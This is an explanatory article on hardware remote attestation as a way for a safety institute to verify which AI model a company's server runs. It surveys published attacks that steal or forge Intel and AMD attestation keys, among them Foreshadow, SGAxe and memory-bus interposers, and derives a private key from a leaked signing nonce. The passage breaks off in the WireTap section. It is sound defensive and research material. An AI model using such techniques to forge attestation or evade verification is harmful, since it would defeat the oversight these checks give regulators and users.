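# Compromised hardware roots of trust and extracted attestation keys

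## How a chip vouches for the software it runs

In remote attestation, a processor signs a statement about the software loaded on it so that a remote party can check that software. Cloud customers use it to confirm that a rented server runs their program, unmodified, before they send it anything confidential. Trust in the statement depends on secrets inside the processor and on the company that makes the processor and certifies its keys, which for most servers is Intel or AMD.

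Suppose a safety institute has tested an AI model that a company in another country runs on servers in its own data centre. Months later, the institute wants to know whether a given server still runs the same code and the same weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model behaves). Instead of taking the company's word or sending an inspector, the institute (the verifier) can use attestation. It sends a challenge over the network and gets back a signed document with a fingerprint of the software the server loaded. The company (the operator) may have a reason to cheat, for instance because a smaller model costs less to run.

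The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length computed from a file of any size. Changing a single byte of the file produces a very different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file. The hash of the software and settings loaded at launch is called the measurement.

A digital signature ties the measurement to a key. The holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed exactly this message. The verifier learns whose public key it is from a certificate, a short document in which an authority signs a statement that the key belongs to a given holder. The authority's own key may need a certificate in turn, and so on up to a root key, which the verifier accepts without further proof. In attestation, the root key belongs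 to the chip maker.

### What the hardware protects, and against whom

A hash taken at launch is of little use if the operator can change the program afterward. On an ordinary cloud server the operator can do this, because the hypervisor, the software that runs the server's virtual machines, has complete access to their memory and registers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that blocks this access. Intel SGX isolates an enclave, a protected region that holds one program or part of one. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine.

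These designs have to withstand a hostile hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the firm Confidential.ai, describes one that can read and write any region of host memory, decide which physical memory backs the protected virtual machine, inject interrupts, and pause or snapshot the machine at will. AMD encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and a hardware table catches attempts to swap, replay or remap its pages. The trust boundary runs around the processor package and excludes memory modules, attached devices and all other software on the host.

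### Intel's chain

Intel burns two secret keys into the fuses of each SGX processor during manufacture. Sharemind's *Intel SGX Remote Attestation*, a documentation page for a confidential-computing product, explains that Intel keeps a copy of the Root Provisioning Key so that it can work out each chip's public key and certify it. The Root Sealing Key is random, and Intel states in a support article last reviewed in July 2024 that it removes all traces of this key from its systems after burning it in. Outsiders can't check that claim, or how carefully Intel guards its copies of the Root Provisioning Keys.

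Software cannot read either secret directly. An enclave can use them only through the EGETKEY instruction, which mixes a fused secret with facts about the enclave and returns a key. Those facts include who signed the enclave's code and the security version, a number that indicates the patch level of microcode and firmware. Enclaves with different signers therefore get different keys from the same fuses.

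The processor derives the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from the Root Provisioning Key, the identity of the enclave's signer and the security version. Only the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which Intel writes and signs, uses the PCK. An enclave with another signer would get a different key, for which no Intel certificate exists. A patched machine has a new PCK because its security version has changed. Intel runs the same derivation on its own copy of the Root Provisioning Key, keeps the public half of the resulting key and publishes it in a PCK certificate. An intermediate Intel key signs that certificate, and Intel's root key signs the intermediate key's certificate.

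The PCK vouches for a second Intel program, the Quoting Enclave, which holds the attestation key; it does not sign reports about customers' software. According to the reference manual for Intel's quoting library (Intel, 2025), the Quoting Enclave obtains its sealing key at the current security version, expands it into 320 pseudorandom bits and makes a signing key pair from them. It can therefore recreate the same attestation key after every restart without storing it, and the key changes whenever the security version does. The Quoting Enclave then puts a hash of the new public key in a hardware report about itself, and the Provisioning Certification Enclave signs that report with the PCK.

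The manual doesn't specify which of the two fused secrets the sealing key comes from, but according to a reply to a user named Danko on Intel's community forum, sealing keys derive from the Root Sealing Key. So the attestation key depends on a secret that Intel says it has destroyed, while the proof that the attestation key is genuine depends on the Root Provisioning Key, which Intel keeps. Anyone who obtained a chip's Root Provisioning Key could certify an attestation key of their own making, and Intel can always do so.

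This account fits a machine whose PCK comes straight from the fuses. Servers with Xeon Scalable processors add a step, even when only one processor is installed. According to Intel's guide to enabling TDX, the processors in such a server negotiate shared platform keys, and the firmware puts these in a file called the platform manifest, encrypted so that only Intel can read them. The operator sends the manifest to Intel's registration service, which checks that it comes from a genuine, unrevoked platform. According to Intel's documentation for the service, it also stores the platform's root keys and later derives the public PCKs from them. The operator has to register again after swapping a processor or wiping the flash memory that holds the shared keys. The certified key on these servers, which are the kind a data centre is likely to have, is therefore created after the machine leaves the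 factory.

### From challenge to verdict

Suppose the company's model runs inside an enclave on such a server, and the institute has sent a fresh random number as its challenge.

1. The software in the enclave asks the processor for a hardware report. The processor fills in the measurement and the security version, adds 64 bytes of the software's choosing, and attaches an authentication code that another enclave on the same machine can check.
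2. The Quoting Enclave checks the code, which tells it that the report originated on its own machine, and signs the report with the attestation key. Intel calls the result a quote.
3. The quoting software attaches the PCK's signature over the Quoting Enclave's own report, together with the chain of PCK certificates.
4. The operator sends the quote to the institute.

If the 64 free bytes contain a hash of the institute's random number, the quote cannot be an old one from the day of the test. If the hash also covers a public encryption key that the enclave has just generated, the institute can open an encrypted connection that ends inside the measured software.

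TDX uses the same attestation process for whole virtual machines. Its Quoting Enclave is an SGX enclave, so a server must have SGX enabled to attest a TDX virtual machine. An SGX weakness that exposes the attestation key therefore undermines TDX reports too.

The institute then checks each link in the chain. It verifies the certificates up to Intel's root key and consults Intel's revocation lists. It checks that the PCK signed the Quoting Enclave's report and that this report contains the hash of the attestation key in the quote. It also compares the Quoting Enclave's identity with the published one, because Intel allows third parties to write and sign their own Quoting Enclaves. Next, it checks the signature over the model server's report and compares the security version with Intel's current list. Intel's library automates all these checks. The institute does two final checks itself, confirming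 that the measurement equals the value it computed for the model it tested and that the 64 bytes contain its random number.

The library can reject a quote, pass it, or return a result in between. It rejects a quote for a bad signature, a revoked key or platform, or an unspecified failure. The intermediate results cover machines that lack patches, need a different configuration, or run enclaves that must themselves contain software defences. Intel tells callers who want strict compliance to accept only a clean pass, checked against a trusted clock and with unexpired supporting data. That data, which includes the revocation lists, currently expires 30 days after download. But expired data does not by itself make the library return an error, and the manual explains how a verifier can grant a grace period to machines whose owners have not yet patched them. Two honest verifiers can therefore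 reach different conclusions about the same quote. A lenient policy is a real risk for the institute, because security versions usually fall out of date when somebody has published an attack on them.

### AMD's shorter chain

AMD uses a separate small processor on the same die, the AMD Secure Processor, instead of a pair of special enclaves like Intel's. It starts before the main cores, runs its own firmware and signs attestation reports. Its usual signing key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which the chip derives from its fused secrets and the versions of its firmware and microcode. The derivation is one-way, so someone who steals the key for one version should not be able to compute the key for another. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip at each version.

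Some cloud providers dislike that the VCEK reveals which physical chip signed a report. AMD offers them the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which comes from a seed that AMD keeps for the provider. Its certificate omits the chip's identifier. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that the verifier instead learns that the report came from one of that provider's machines.

The Secure Processor also computes the measurement, page by page, while it builds the virtual machine. For each page it calculates

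new digest = SHA-384(previous digest, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions)

where SHA-384 is a hash function with 48 bytes of output. Because each step includes the previous digest, the final value changes if anyone alters a byte, loads a page at another address or changes the order of loading. It covers the firmware, the operating system kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's launch options, but nothing that the machine loads after boot, so for an AI model's weights to count, the measured software has to check them itself. The institute needs to know the right value in advance. It can compute it only if the operator's software builds to exactly the same bytes every time, and a timestamp inside one program file is enough to spoil that.

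The two companies' reports carry similar contents.

| Item | Intel SGX quote | AMD SEV-SNP report |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 32-byte hash of the enclave, plus a hash of its signer's key | 48-byte launch digest |
| Free data | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Patch level | Security versions of the processor, the attested enclave and Intel's two enclaves | Four values: running, reported, committed and at launch |
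| Settings | Flags for the enclave's attributes | Launch policy, state of the platform, active mitigations |
| Chip identity | Platform identifier in the PCK certificate | Chip identifier |
| Signature | By the attestation key, which the PCK certifies | By the VCEK or VLEK, which AMD certifies |

AMD's four patch levels can differ. After a firmware update, the chip may keep signing with the key for the older version until AMD has issued a certificate for the new one. A verifier therefore applies its minimum to the reported value, which determines the signing key.

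Verification works as it does for Intel, but with fewer links in the certificate chain. The verifier reads the chip identifier and version from the report, fetches the matching certificate from AMD, and checks the chain, the revocation list and the signature before examining the report's contents. Asad and colleagues recommend two precautions that software documentation often omits. The verifier should keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate, because an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded copy with a false one. It should also reject any report from a machine launched in debug mode.

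Intel and AMD keep their keys in different places, which matters for theft. Intel's attestation key is in an enclave's memory, which the processor encrypts and stores in the server's ordinary memory modules, while AMD's signing key stays in the Secure Processor.

### EPID, Intel's earlier scheme

Intel designed its first attestation scheme for SGX to protect privacy. A chip that signs with its own certified key identifies itself to everyone who checks the signature, which is undesirable for a personal computer. The company therefore used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a form of direct anonymous attestation, according to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018).

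In EPID, chips belong to groups. A new processor contacted Intel's provisioning service, proved that it held a key from its fuses, and joined a group, obtaining a private member key that served as its attestation key. The processor encrypted the member key with a sealing key and stored it on the computer, and the Quoting Enclave decrypted it whenever it had to sign. A single group public key verifies all members' signatures. A valid signature shows that some member of the group made it, but not which one.

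Verifiers could not check an EPID quote themselves, so they sent it to an Intel service that returned a signed verdict. Intel later said this did not suit data centres with no internet access at runtime, organisations reluctant to outsource trust decisions, peer-to-peer networks that wanted no single point of verification, or users whose requirements conflicted with EPID's privacy. Anonymity also weakened security, because a forgery made with one chip's stolen member key carries a valid group signature. A verifier cannot tell the stolen key from the honest ones until Intel has identified it and put it on a revocation list. SGX now supports only the scheme with PCK certificates, according to Intel's page on its attestation services, but the early attacks on attestation keys targeted EPID.

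### What a valid report leaves to assumption

A valid report proves that a private key certified by Intel or AMD signed this measurement together with these 64 bytes. Asad and colleagues draw stronger conclusions from a report, for example that genuine AMD hardware produced it and that the virtual machine started from the measured bytes. Those conclusions are reasonable, but each depends on assumptions that the signature cannot prove.

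1. The key never left the chip. A copied key produces signatures as good as the original's, on any computer and over any measurement the thief cares to write down. In Intel's case the same goes for the PCK, and for the root secrets from which the keys descend.
2. The chip measured truthfully. The key may be perfectly safe while a flaw in the processor or its firmware lets the operator obtain a signature over the tested model's measurement with something else in memory.
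3. The vendor certified only real chips. A certificate for a key that exists only in a file looks to the verifier like any other. The institute relies here on Intel's or AMD's honesty, and also on the security of their signing systems.
4. The machine is the one the verifier means. The company could keep one honest server to answer the institute's challenges and serve its users from others. A chip identifier in the report distinguishes one processor from another, but, as Sakurai stresses, existing attestation does not reveal which organisation manages the machine.

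Even if all of this held, the report would also have limits. It describes the software only at launch, so it would not reveal an intruder who took over the server an hour later. The measurement identifies the code, which lets the institute confirm that the server started with the code it had examined, but does not show that the code is free of security holes.

### What the vendors exclude

A threat model states which attacks a system is designed to withstand. Asad and colleagues list several attacks that AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP leaves out and that would be useful to a dishonest operator. SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, since whoever runs the host can switch the machine off. It does not fully prevent side channels, through which an attacker infers secrets from timing or from shared parts of the processor. Bugs in the protected software are its owner's responsibility, and the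 design fails if AMD's manufacturing or firmware is compromised.

The most consequential exclusion is physical attack on the running machine. An attacker with access to the hardware can open the processor package or disturb its voltage, but a more practical method is to fit an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory that observes or alters the traffic. That traffic is encrypted, but current server TEEs use deterministic memory encryption, which turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. Sakurai identifies this as a major common cause of the interposer attacks published in 2025. The older SGX design for personal computers varied the encryption on every write and resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Restoring such protection means changing the encryption hardware inside the processor,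 and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for that.

When a researcher affiliated with the security firm Positive Technologies announced in August 2024 that he had extracted SGX's fused keys, Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to the systems they tested, and that those systems lacked current mitigations and a recommended write protection. Intel has also proposed that owners sign endorsements of their machines so that a verifier can see who holds the hardware, which treats physical security as something the owner provides.

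AMD's current firmware checks at boot for one kind of memory tampering, in which two addresses lead to the same physical location, and records in the attestation report that it completed the check. Newer AMD processors can also hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor. This stops software from reading the ciphertext, but an interposer can still read it from the wires outside the processor.

Asad and colleagues describe the odd division of trust that results. The same company usually runs a cloud's hypervisor and owns the building, but under the threat model, the company is untrusted in the first role and trusted in the second. This can be reasonable for a cloud customer, because a large provider has much to lose and little to gain from soldering probes onto its own servers. The safety institute is in a worse position. It asked for attestation because it did not want to rely on the company's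 word, and the company has the server, the time and the privacy to do whatever it likes to the memory bus.

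## Stealing the signing key with software: Foreshadow and SGAxe

The first public thefts of an SGX attestation key used only software. In 2018, two research teams that had independently found the same flaw showed that a program running on an ordinary computer could copy the key out of Intel's Quoting Enclave. In 2020, a partly overlapping group repeated the theft on a newer processor with all of Intel's patches installed. The stolen keys belonged to EPID, the group-signature scheme Intel then used for SGX. Both attacks exploited the way modern processors start executing instructions before earlier ones have finished.

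### Traces of cancelled work

Fetching data from main memory takes a processor far longer than a simple calculation. Instead of waiting, the processor runs later instructions before determining whether the program needs them or is allowed to run them, which is called speculative execution. If an instruction turns out to be unneeded or forbidden, the processor discards its results and the program continues as if it had never run.

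The clean-up is incomplete because it doesn't remove any data that a cancelled instruction has already loaded into the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip that hold recently used data. The first-level data cache, the smallest and fastest, held 32 KiB in the machines discussed here. Programs can't list a cache's contents, but they can time a read to tell whether the data was cached, because cached data arrives noticeably sooner.

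*Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker can read secrets through the cache. The attacker sets aside 256 blocks of memory, one for each possible byte value, and clears them from the cache. Instructions that the processor will later cancel read a secret byte and access the block with that number. The attacker then times a read of each block, and the number of the fastest one is the secret byte.

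Meltdown, disclosed in January 2018, used this trick to read the operating system's memory from an ordinary program. It did not work on enclaves. A forbidden read of the operating system's memory causes an error, and Meltdown exploited the short interval before the processor dealt with that error. A read of enclave memory from outside causes no error. The processor returns a dummy value, and the cancelled instructions receive only that value.

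### Foreshadow

The check that substitutes the dummy value runs only after another check has succeeded. Every memory access first goes through the page tables, which record which addresses are valid and where their data sits. The operating system controls these tables, even though SGX is designed to protect against a hostile operating system. If the attacker marks an enclave's page as absent, the access fails at the page tables and never reaches the SGX check. The processor should have stopped there, but a vulnerable chip briefly continued with the physical address in the failed entry and passed whatever the first-level cache held for that address to instructions it would later cancel. Intel called the flaw L1 Terminal Fault.

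SGX encrypts enclave memory only outside the processor package, so data in the cache is unencrypted. Foreshadow could read only data in the first-level cache, but a hostile operating system could load enclave data there using SGX's own paging instructions. Intel provided these instructions because protected memory was scarce and operating systems needed to move encrypted enclave pages out to ordinary memory and back. When a page returned, the processor decrypted all 4 KB of it into the first-level cache. The operating system could therefore make any page of an enclave readable to Foreshadow, even while the enclave was idle.

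This undercut Intel's position that enclave developers were responsible for preventing side-channel attacks. Earlier speculative attacks on SGX had relied on particular patterns in the victim's code, which a developer could in principle remove. Foreshadow worked even against an enclave with flawless code, and the basic version ran without administrator rights.

Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018), in *Foreshadow*, tried it on enclaves that Intel had written. These were hard targets, since their authors knew SGX in detail and erased sensitive data as soon as the code had finished with it. The researchers took keys from two of them:

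- The Launch Enclave controls which other enclaves may start on a machine. With its secrets in hand, the researchers launched rogue production enclaves.
- The Quoting Enclave signs remote reports. The researchers took its sealing key, decrypted the stored attestation key with it, and could then sign a report about any measurement they liked.

The researchers also forged local reports, which enclaves on the same machine use to check one another. Intel's attestation service approved their forged remote attestations. According to their *Foreshadow* website, the code they had "proved" to be in a genuine enclave was running outside SGX, under their complete control.

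That test is stronger evidence than a measured leak rate would be, because Intel's own service checked the signature, and a signature is either valid or not. Speculative leaks are unreliable, and Van Bulck and colleagues found that seemingly insignificant changes to the code could decide whether the attack succeeded. They also had to guess at the underlying flaw, because Intel publishes little about how its processors work internally.

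A thief with the attestation key can use a forged report to steal secrets as well as to misstate what software is running. He can put his own encryption key into the signed report, so that the remote party's encrypted connection ends with him instead of inside the enclave. He can then read everything the remote party sends and forge the enclave's replies.

### One key, millions of processors

Van Bulck and colleagues wrote that the keys they extracted "affect millions of devices". An EPID signature identifies only the signer's group, and a group contained millions of processors, so a key extracted from one laptop could be used to forge a report that appeared to come from any of them. A verifier that received a forged report had no way to exclude the thief without also excluding the honest members.

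*CacheQuote* (Dall, De Micheli and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways Intel could revoke an EPID key. If the revocation manager has the stolen private key, it adds the key to a blacklist. If it has only a signature made with the key, it can list the signature, and every signer must then prove that the listed signature is not its own. Neither method helps much against a thief who keeps the key secret, because his forged reports look like everyone else's and nobody knows which signature to list.

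The attacker is also unlikely to leave evidence on the machine. Foreshadow leaves no traces in typical log files, according to its authors, and an attacker who installs a malicious driver can probably alter the logs afterwards.

EPID had a less private mode that let a service recognise two reports from the same machine. Intel recommended this mode by default. If an attacker used one stolen key to pose as a thousand servers, a service using this mode would see the same pseudonym on every report, and its operator could become suspicious. In the fully anonymous mode, the reports would appear to come from a thousand unrelated servers.

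### Intel's response to Foreshadow

The KU Leuven team told Intel about the flaw on 3 January 2018. The other team, from the Technion, Michigan, Adelaide and the Australian research agency CSIRO, reported it on 23 January. Intel confirmed that the flaw affected all Core processors with SGX, at that time the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, but not Atom processors. Its engineers then found two related variants that could let one virtual machine in a cloud read data belonging to another or to the hypervisor.

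Intel had already released microcode updates when Foreshadow became public in August 2018, and it said that operating system and hypervisor updates were available the same day, according to eWEEK's *Intel SGX at Risk From Foreshadow Speculative Execution Attack* (2018). According to Anjuna, which sells software for running programs in enclaves, the new microcode emptied the first-level cache whenever the processor left an enclave. It also raised the security version, and Intel's service stopped accepting the old EPID group. Intel's Leslie Culbertson promised hardware changes in later chips, starting with the Cascade Lake server processors, according to bit-tech.

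Van Bulck and colleagues were careful to say that they had found a bug in SGX's implementation and had not refuted its design. That was fair on the evidence available in 2018, because Intel could respond to the attack by flushing the cache, and did.

### CacheQuote

Dall and colleagues, who also reported to Intel in January 2018, attacked the Quoting Enclave with an older kind of side channel and recovered only part of the EPID key. With that part they could tell which signatures came from the same machine, but they could not forge signatures.

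An EPID private key has several components. One is a random number *f*, and the others amount to the issuer's signature on *f*. Each report includes a pair of values *B* and *K*, with *K* = *B*^*f*, together with a proof that the signer knows *f*. Part of the proof is the number

*s* = *r* + *c* · *f* (mod *p*)

where *p* is a fixed large prime, *c* comes from hashing public values, and *r* is a fresh random number that the signer keeps secret. As long as *r* is completely unknown, *s* reveals nothing about *f*. Intel's code, however, leaked the length of one such random number through the cache. The researchers watched which parts of the first-level cache the Quoting Enclave used while it signed, and from this they could tell when the number was unusually short. Each short value narrows the possibilities for the secret a little, and with enough signatures a standard mathematical technique,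 lattice reduction, finds the secret exactly.

Anyone who has *f* can test whether *K* equals *B*^*f* in any report, and a match identifies the machine that produced it. Forging a report also requires the issuer's signature on *f*, which did not leak.

The attack did little practical damage because the Quoting Enclave encrypts its signatures to the attestation provider before they leave the machine, so only the provider sees the values the calculation needs. Intel was the only provider, so the attack let Intel break its own privacy promise. The researchers tested it on a Dell laptop with a Skylake i7-6500U, using a copy of the Quoting Enclave modified to encrypt to their own key. The flaw (CVE-2018-3691) was in Intel's signing software rather than in the processor, so fixing it did not require new hardware.

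### From Foreshadow to CacheOut

After Foreshadow, attackers turned from the caches to the small buffers between them. The line fill buffer holds data on its way into the first-level cache and has room for about a dozen entries. In 2019 researchers showed that cancelled instructions could pick up data passing through it. The attacker had little control over which data leaked. Intel called this family of attacks Microarchitectural Data Sampling.

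Intel responded with microcode that overwrites the buffers whenever the processor switches between programs, and with hardware changes in newer chips. In November 2019 it also released a fix for a variant that exploits TSX, a feature for grouping memory operations into transactions.

*CacheOut* (2020) got around the overwriting. When the processor needs room in the first-level cache, it evicts older data, and data that a program has modified can pass through the line fill buffer on its way out. An attacker could wait until the processor had overwritten the buffer, then force the eviction and use the TSX variant to read the data as it passed through. He could also choose which data to evict, instead of having to take whatever passed through the buffer. *Risk Analysis of Intel SGX and Other TEEs*, a survey of SGX breaks, cites CacheOut as evidence that the understanding of processor bugs and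 the ability to fix them are still immature.

### SGAxe

In *SGAxe* (2020), Van Schaik, Kwong, Genkin and colleagues used CacheOut to target the attestation key. Several demonstrations since Foreshadow, including CacheOut's, had attacked quoting enclaves that the researchers had built and signed themselves. *SGAxe*, like Foreshadow, attacked the genuine quoting enclave, which Intel had compiled and signed.

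The machine attacked in SGAxe had a Core i9-9900K, a Coffee Lake Refresh processor with hardware protection against Meltdown, Foreshadow and the buffer attacks. The researchers installed Intel's latest microcode and Quoting Enclave, disabled the integrated graphics, which Intel considered a risk to SGX, and enabled the protection against voltage tampering. Operating systems had disabled TSX on these machines by default, and the researchers turned it back on. SGX's threat model allows this because it assumes a hostile operating system, and Intel's microcode was supposed to make TSX safe around enclaves. Before the attack, Intel's attestation server reported the machine as trusted.

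The target was again the sealing key that protects the attestation key on disk. The Quoting Enclave derives this key when it needs it and wipes it from memory straight after use, so the researchers had to stop the enclave between those two steps. An operating system can interrupt an enclave by withdrawing permission to run a page of its code. The researchers did this repeatedly until the Quoting Enclave had just prepared the key, then never let it run again, so no software defence inside the enclave could respond. Intel's recent protection against an attack called Load Value Injection made the timing easier, because enclave functions now returned through a single shared routine where the researchers could stop the enclave.

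They then read the frozen memory through CacheOut, with errors. The AES cipher expands its 16-byte key into a 176-byte schedule, and over five runs the researchers read an average of 148.6 of these bytes correctly, or about 84%. They did not know which bytes were wrong, but the schedule is highly redundant. Each byte is computed from two earlier ones by a fixed rule, so errors show up as bytes that don't fit the rule, and a single correct 16-byte stretch is enough to compute the original key. An ordinary laptop recovered the key within seconds.

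The researchers used the sealing key to decrypt the machine's EPID keys for both the anonymous and the recognisable mode. To use those keys, they modified Intel's published source code for the Quoting Enclave to skip the check that a report came from the processor. They then wrote a false report with "This enclave should not be trusted" in the enclave measurement field and the opening of "Mary had a little lamb" in the free data. Intel's server returned a signed response of OK.

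SGAxe also moved the keys to a Whiskey Lake machine that had failed attestation because of its integrated graphics. Intel's attestation service then identified it as the trusted i9-9900K.

The OK came from version 3 of Intel's attestation interface. Version 4, recently introduced, returned a warning for nearly all machines then available that enclaves might need extra software protection against Load Value Injection. Intel could not check remotely whether an enclave had that protection, so it left the judgement to the verifier. The messaging service Signal already treated the warning as a pass. The warning did little to help verifiers detect dishonest machines, because almost every honest machine triggered it too.

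Van Schaik and colleagues examined how a forger could attack services built on SGX. Signal planned to match users' address books inside an enclave so that its own servers could not read them. A malicious operator could show users a valid report for the published code while running code that records every contact. Signal had also designed a group of enclaves to limit guesses at users' passwords, with each member checking the others by attestation. A forged member could take over as leader and send users arbitrary responses. The researchers also considered Town Crier, a service that fetches outside data for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. A cautious contract might take a majority vote among several Town Crier machines, but in EPID's anonymous mode a verifier cannot tell whether reports come from different machines, so a single stolen key can sign for all the voters.

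The repair took longer than the one for Foreshadow. The researchers notified Intel in October 2019 and agreed with the company to publish the first results on CacheOut and SGX on 27 January 2020. Intel scheduled the microcode for 9 June 2020. For more than four months, the SGX leak was public, but owners of fully updated machines had no fix to install.

### Later leaks, and the secrets that stayed in the fuses

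AEPIC Leak, which Pietro Borrello and colleagues published in 2022, read stale data from the processor without relying on speculation or timing. On some recent Intel processors, certain registers of the interrupt controller, the part of the chip that handles signals from devices, returned data left over from transfers between the caches. That data could come from enclaves, and the researchers used it to recover encryption keys and SGX attestation keys. Downfall, which Daniel Moghimi published in 2023, exploited an instruction that gathers scattered values from memory. It leaked the contents of internal registers shared by programs on the same core, including encryption keys in use in another virtual machine, and also data from enclaves. Intel issued microcode updates for both.

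All of these attacks read data that an enclave or another program had already handled. They took the sealing keys from memory or caches after the EGETKEY instruction had delivered them, then used those keys to decrypt the files that held the attestation keys. None of the attacks reached the fused secrets, which software cannot read.

This is why a microcode update could restore a machine after a thief had stolen its keys. The update raises the security version, so the same fuses yield a new sealing key, which the thief cannot compute from the old one, and the machine obtains a new attestation key. The thief keeps whatever he decrypted before the update, and his old attestation key still works with any verifier that accepts outdated machines. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* reports that the Blu-ray player PowerDVD accepted them. A thief who had read the Root Sealing Key could have computed the new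 sealing key after every later update and decrypted whatever the machine stored under it.

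## Reading the signing key from memory traffic: WireTap and TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers announced WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks that recovered Intel attestation keys from the wires between a server's processor and its memory. Stephan van Schaik and Daniel Genkin, who had worked on SGAxe, took part in both. Foreshadow, SGAxe and the later leaks read data inside the processor, so Intel could change the processor's behaviour with microcode. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way server processors encrypt memory, which microcode cannot change.

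### Why Intel gave up the integrity tree

The first SGX processors kept a counter for each block of protected memory and increased it with every write. The encryption used this counter, so writing the same data to the same place twice produced two different ciphertexts. The counters sat in ordinary memory, where an attacker with access to the hardware could have reset them to earlier values. A second layer of counters therefore protected the first, a third protected the second, and so on up to a small set inside the chip. This structure, called an integrity tree, let the processor detect altered data and ensured freshness, meaning that data read from memory was the version most recently written.

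The tree used up memory bandwidth, because to read one block the processor might also have to fetch several layers of counters. In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025, first published by Intel in March 2021), Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues weigh two ways of extending the tree. Storing more counters on the chip enlarges the protected memory only in proportion, while adding a layer multiplies it by eight but requires another fetch. Customers had meanwhile begun to run whole applications inside enclaves, which needed far more protected memory than the small programs Intel first had in mind. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel wanted to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, a factor of 2,048, which would have required four more layers in a tree of the same design.

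Intel removed the tree instead. Its server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, a standard method that computes each 16-byte block of ciphertext from the data, a secret key and the block's physical address. The same data encrypts differently at different addresses, but writing it to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. This is called deterministic memory encryption, and it adds only a small delay to each access. AMD's memory encryption is also deterministic. According to Asad and colleagues, its Milan processors use a close relative of AES-XTS with a 128-bit key, and Genoa and later processors can use AES-XTS with a 256-bit key. The longer key makes the cipher harder to break by brute force, but the encryption is still deterministic.

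Intel replaced the protection that the tree gave against hostile software. Server memory has spare storage for error correction, and Intel uses one bit of it to mark data that belongs to an enclave. Ordinary software that reads such data gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. This hides the ciphertext from an attacker who controls only the software, but not from one who taps the wires. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison that the design does not protect against a hardware attacker who alters or replays memory. They do list confidentiality, with a footnote that it holds only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data.

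### Equal ciphertexts reveal equal data

If a program stores a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address, padded with zeros to fill a 16-byte block, an attacker watching the memory traffic sees one ciphertext for "yes" and another for "no". He can't decrypt them, but he can tell when the answer changes, and if he learns the answer once, he can read it from then on. A list of ciphertexts with known meanings, called a dictionary, is valid only for the address where the attacker compiled it.

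A dictionary works only for data with few possible values. A random 16-byte key has 2^128 possible values, too many to list, but programs handle secret numbers in small pieces. To make a signature of the kind Intel uses, a program multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by a secret number *k*. To save time, it first computes a table of small multiples of the point, then works through *k* a few bits at a time, fetching one table entry at each step. With four bits per step, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 look-ups. An observer who recognises the entry in each look-up learns four bits of *k* each time.

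Chuang and colleagues did this to Intel's code by compiling a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts and matching each fetched entry against it.

Careful programmers write cryptographic code to run in constant time, meaning it performs the same steps and touches the same addresses whatever the secret is. This defends against attackers who measure timing or watch the cache, as Dall and colleagues did with EPID. But the entry the program fetches still depends on the secret, and because the encryption is deterministic, an attacker can identify the entry from its ciphertext.

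### From the one-time number to the private key

Intel's attestation key and PCK make signatures with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). The private key is a whole number *d*, smaller than a public number *n* that is close to 2^256 for these keys. For each message, the signer picks a new random number *k* and uses it only once. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The signer multiplies the fixed curve point by *k* and takes *r* from the first coordinate of the result. Then

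*s* = (*z* + *r* · *d*) / *k* (mod *n*)

where *z* is the hash of the message. "Mod *n*" means that only the remainder after division by *n* counts. To divide by *k* in this arithmetic, the signer multiplies by the number whose product with *k* leaves a remainder of 1.

Anyone who receives the message and its signature knows *r*, *s*, *z* and *n*. The equation then has two unknowns, *d* and *k*, and it cannot be solved for either one alone. An attacker who learns *k* has only one unknown left. Multiplying both sides by *k* gives *s* · *k* = *z* + *r* · *d*, so

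*d* = (*s* · *k* − *z*) / *r* (mod *n*)

Small numbers show the calculation. Let *n* = 17, with private key *d* = 5, one-time number *k* = 3 and hash *z* = 4. In real ECDSA, *r* follows from *k*, but here it is chosen freely as 7 to keep the example small. The signer computes

*s* = (4 + 7 · 5) / 3 = 39 / 3 = 13

and publishes the signature (7, 13). An attacker who has read *k* = 3 from the memory traffic computes

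*d* = (13 · 3 − 4) / 7 = 35 / 7 = 5

which is the private key. If he had misread *k* as 4, the same formula would have given 2. He would notice the mistake, because the public key is the fixed point multiplied by *d*, and he can check his result against it.

CacheQuote needed many signatures because it revealed only the length of each signature's one-time number, *k*. Here the attacker reads all of *k*, so one signature is enough to recover the signing key.

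### WireTap

WireTap, by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, came first. According to The Hacker News (2025), it uses an interposer between the processor and the memory module, which an attacker could fit in the supply chain or on a machine they can physically access. The interposer records the traffic without changing it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost below $1,000, using parts that are easy to find second-hand.

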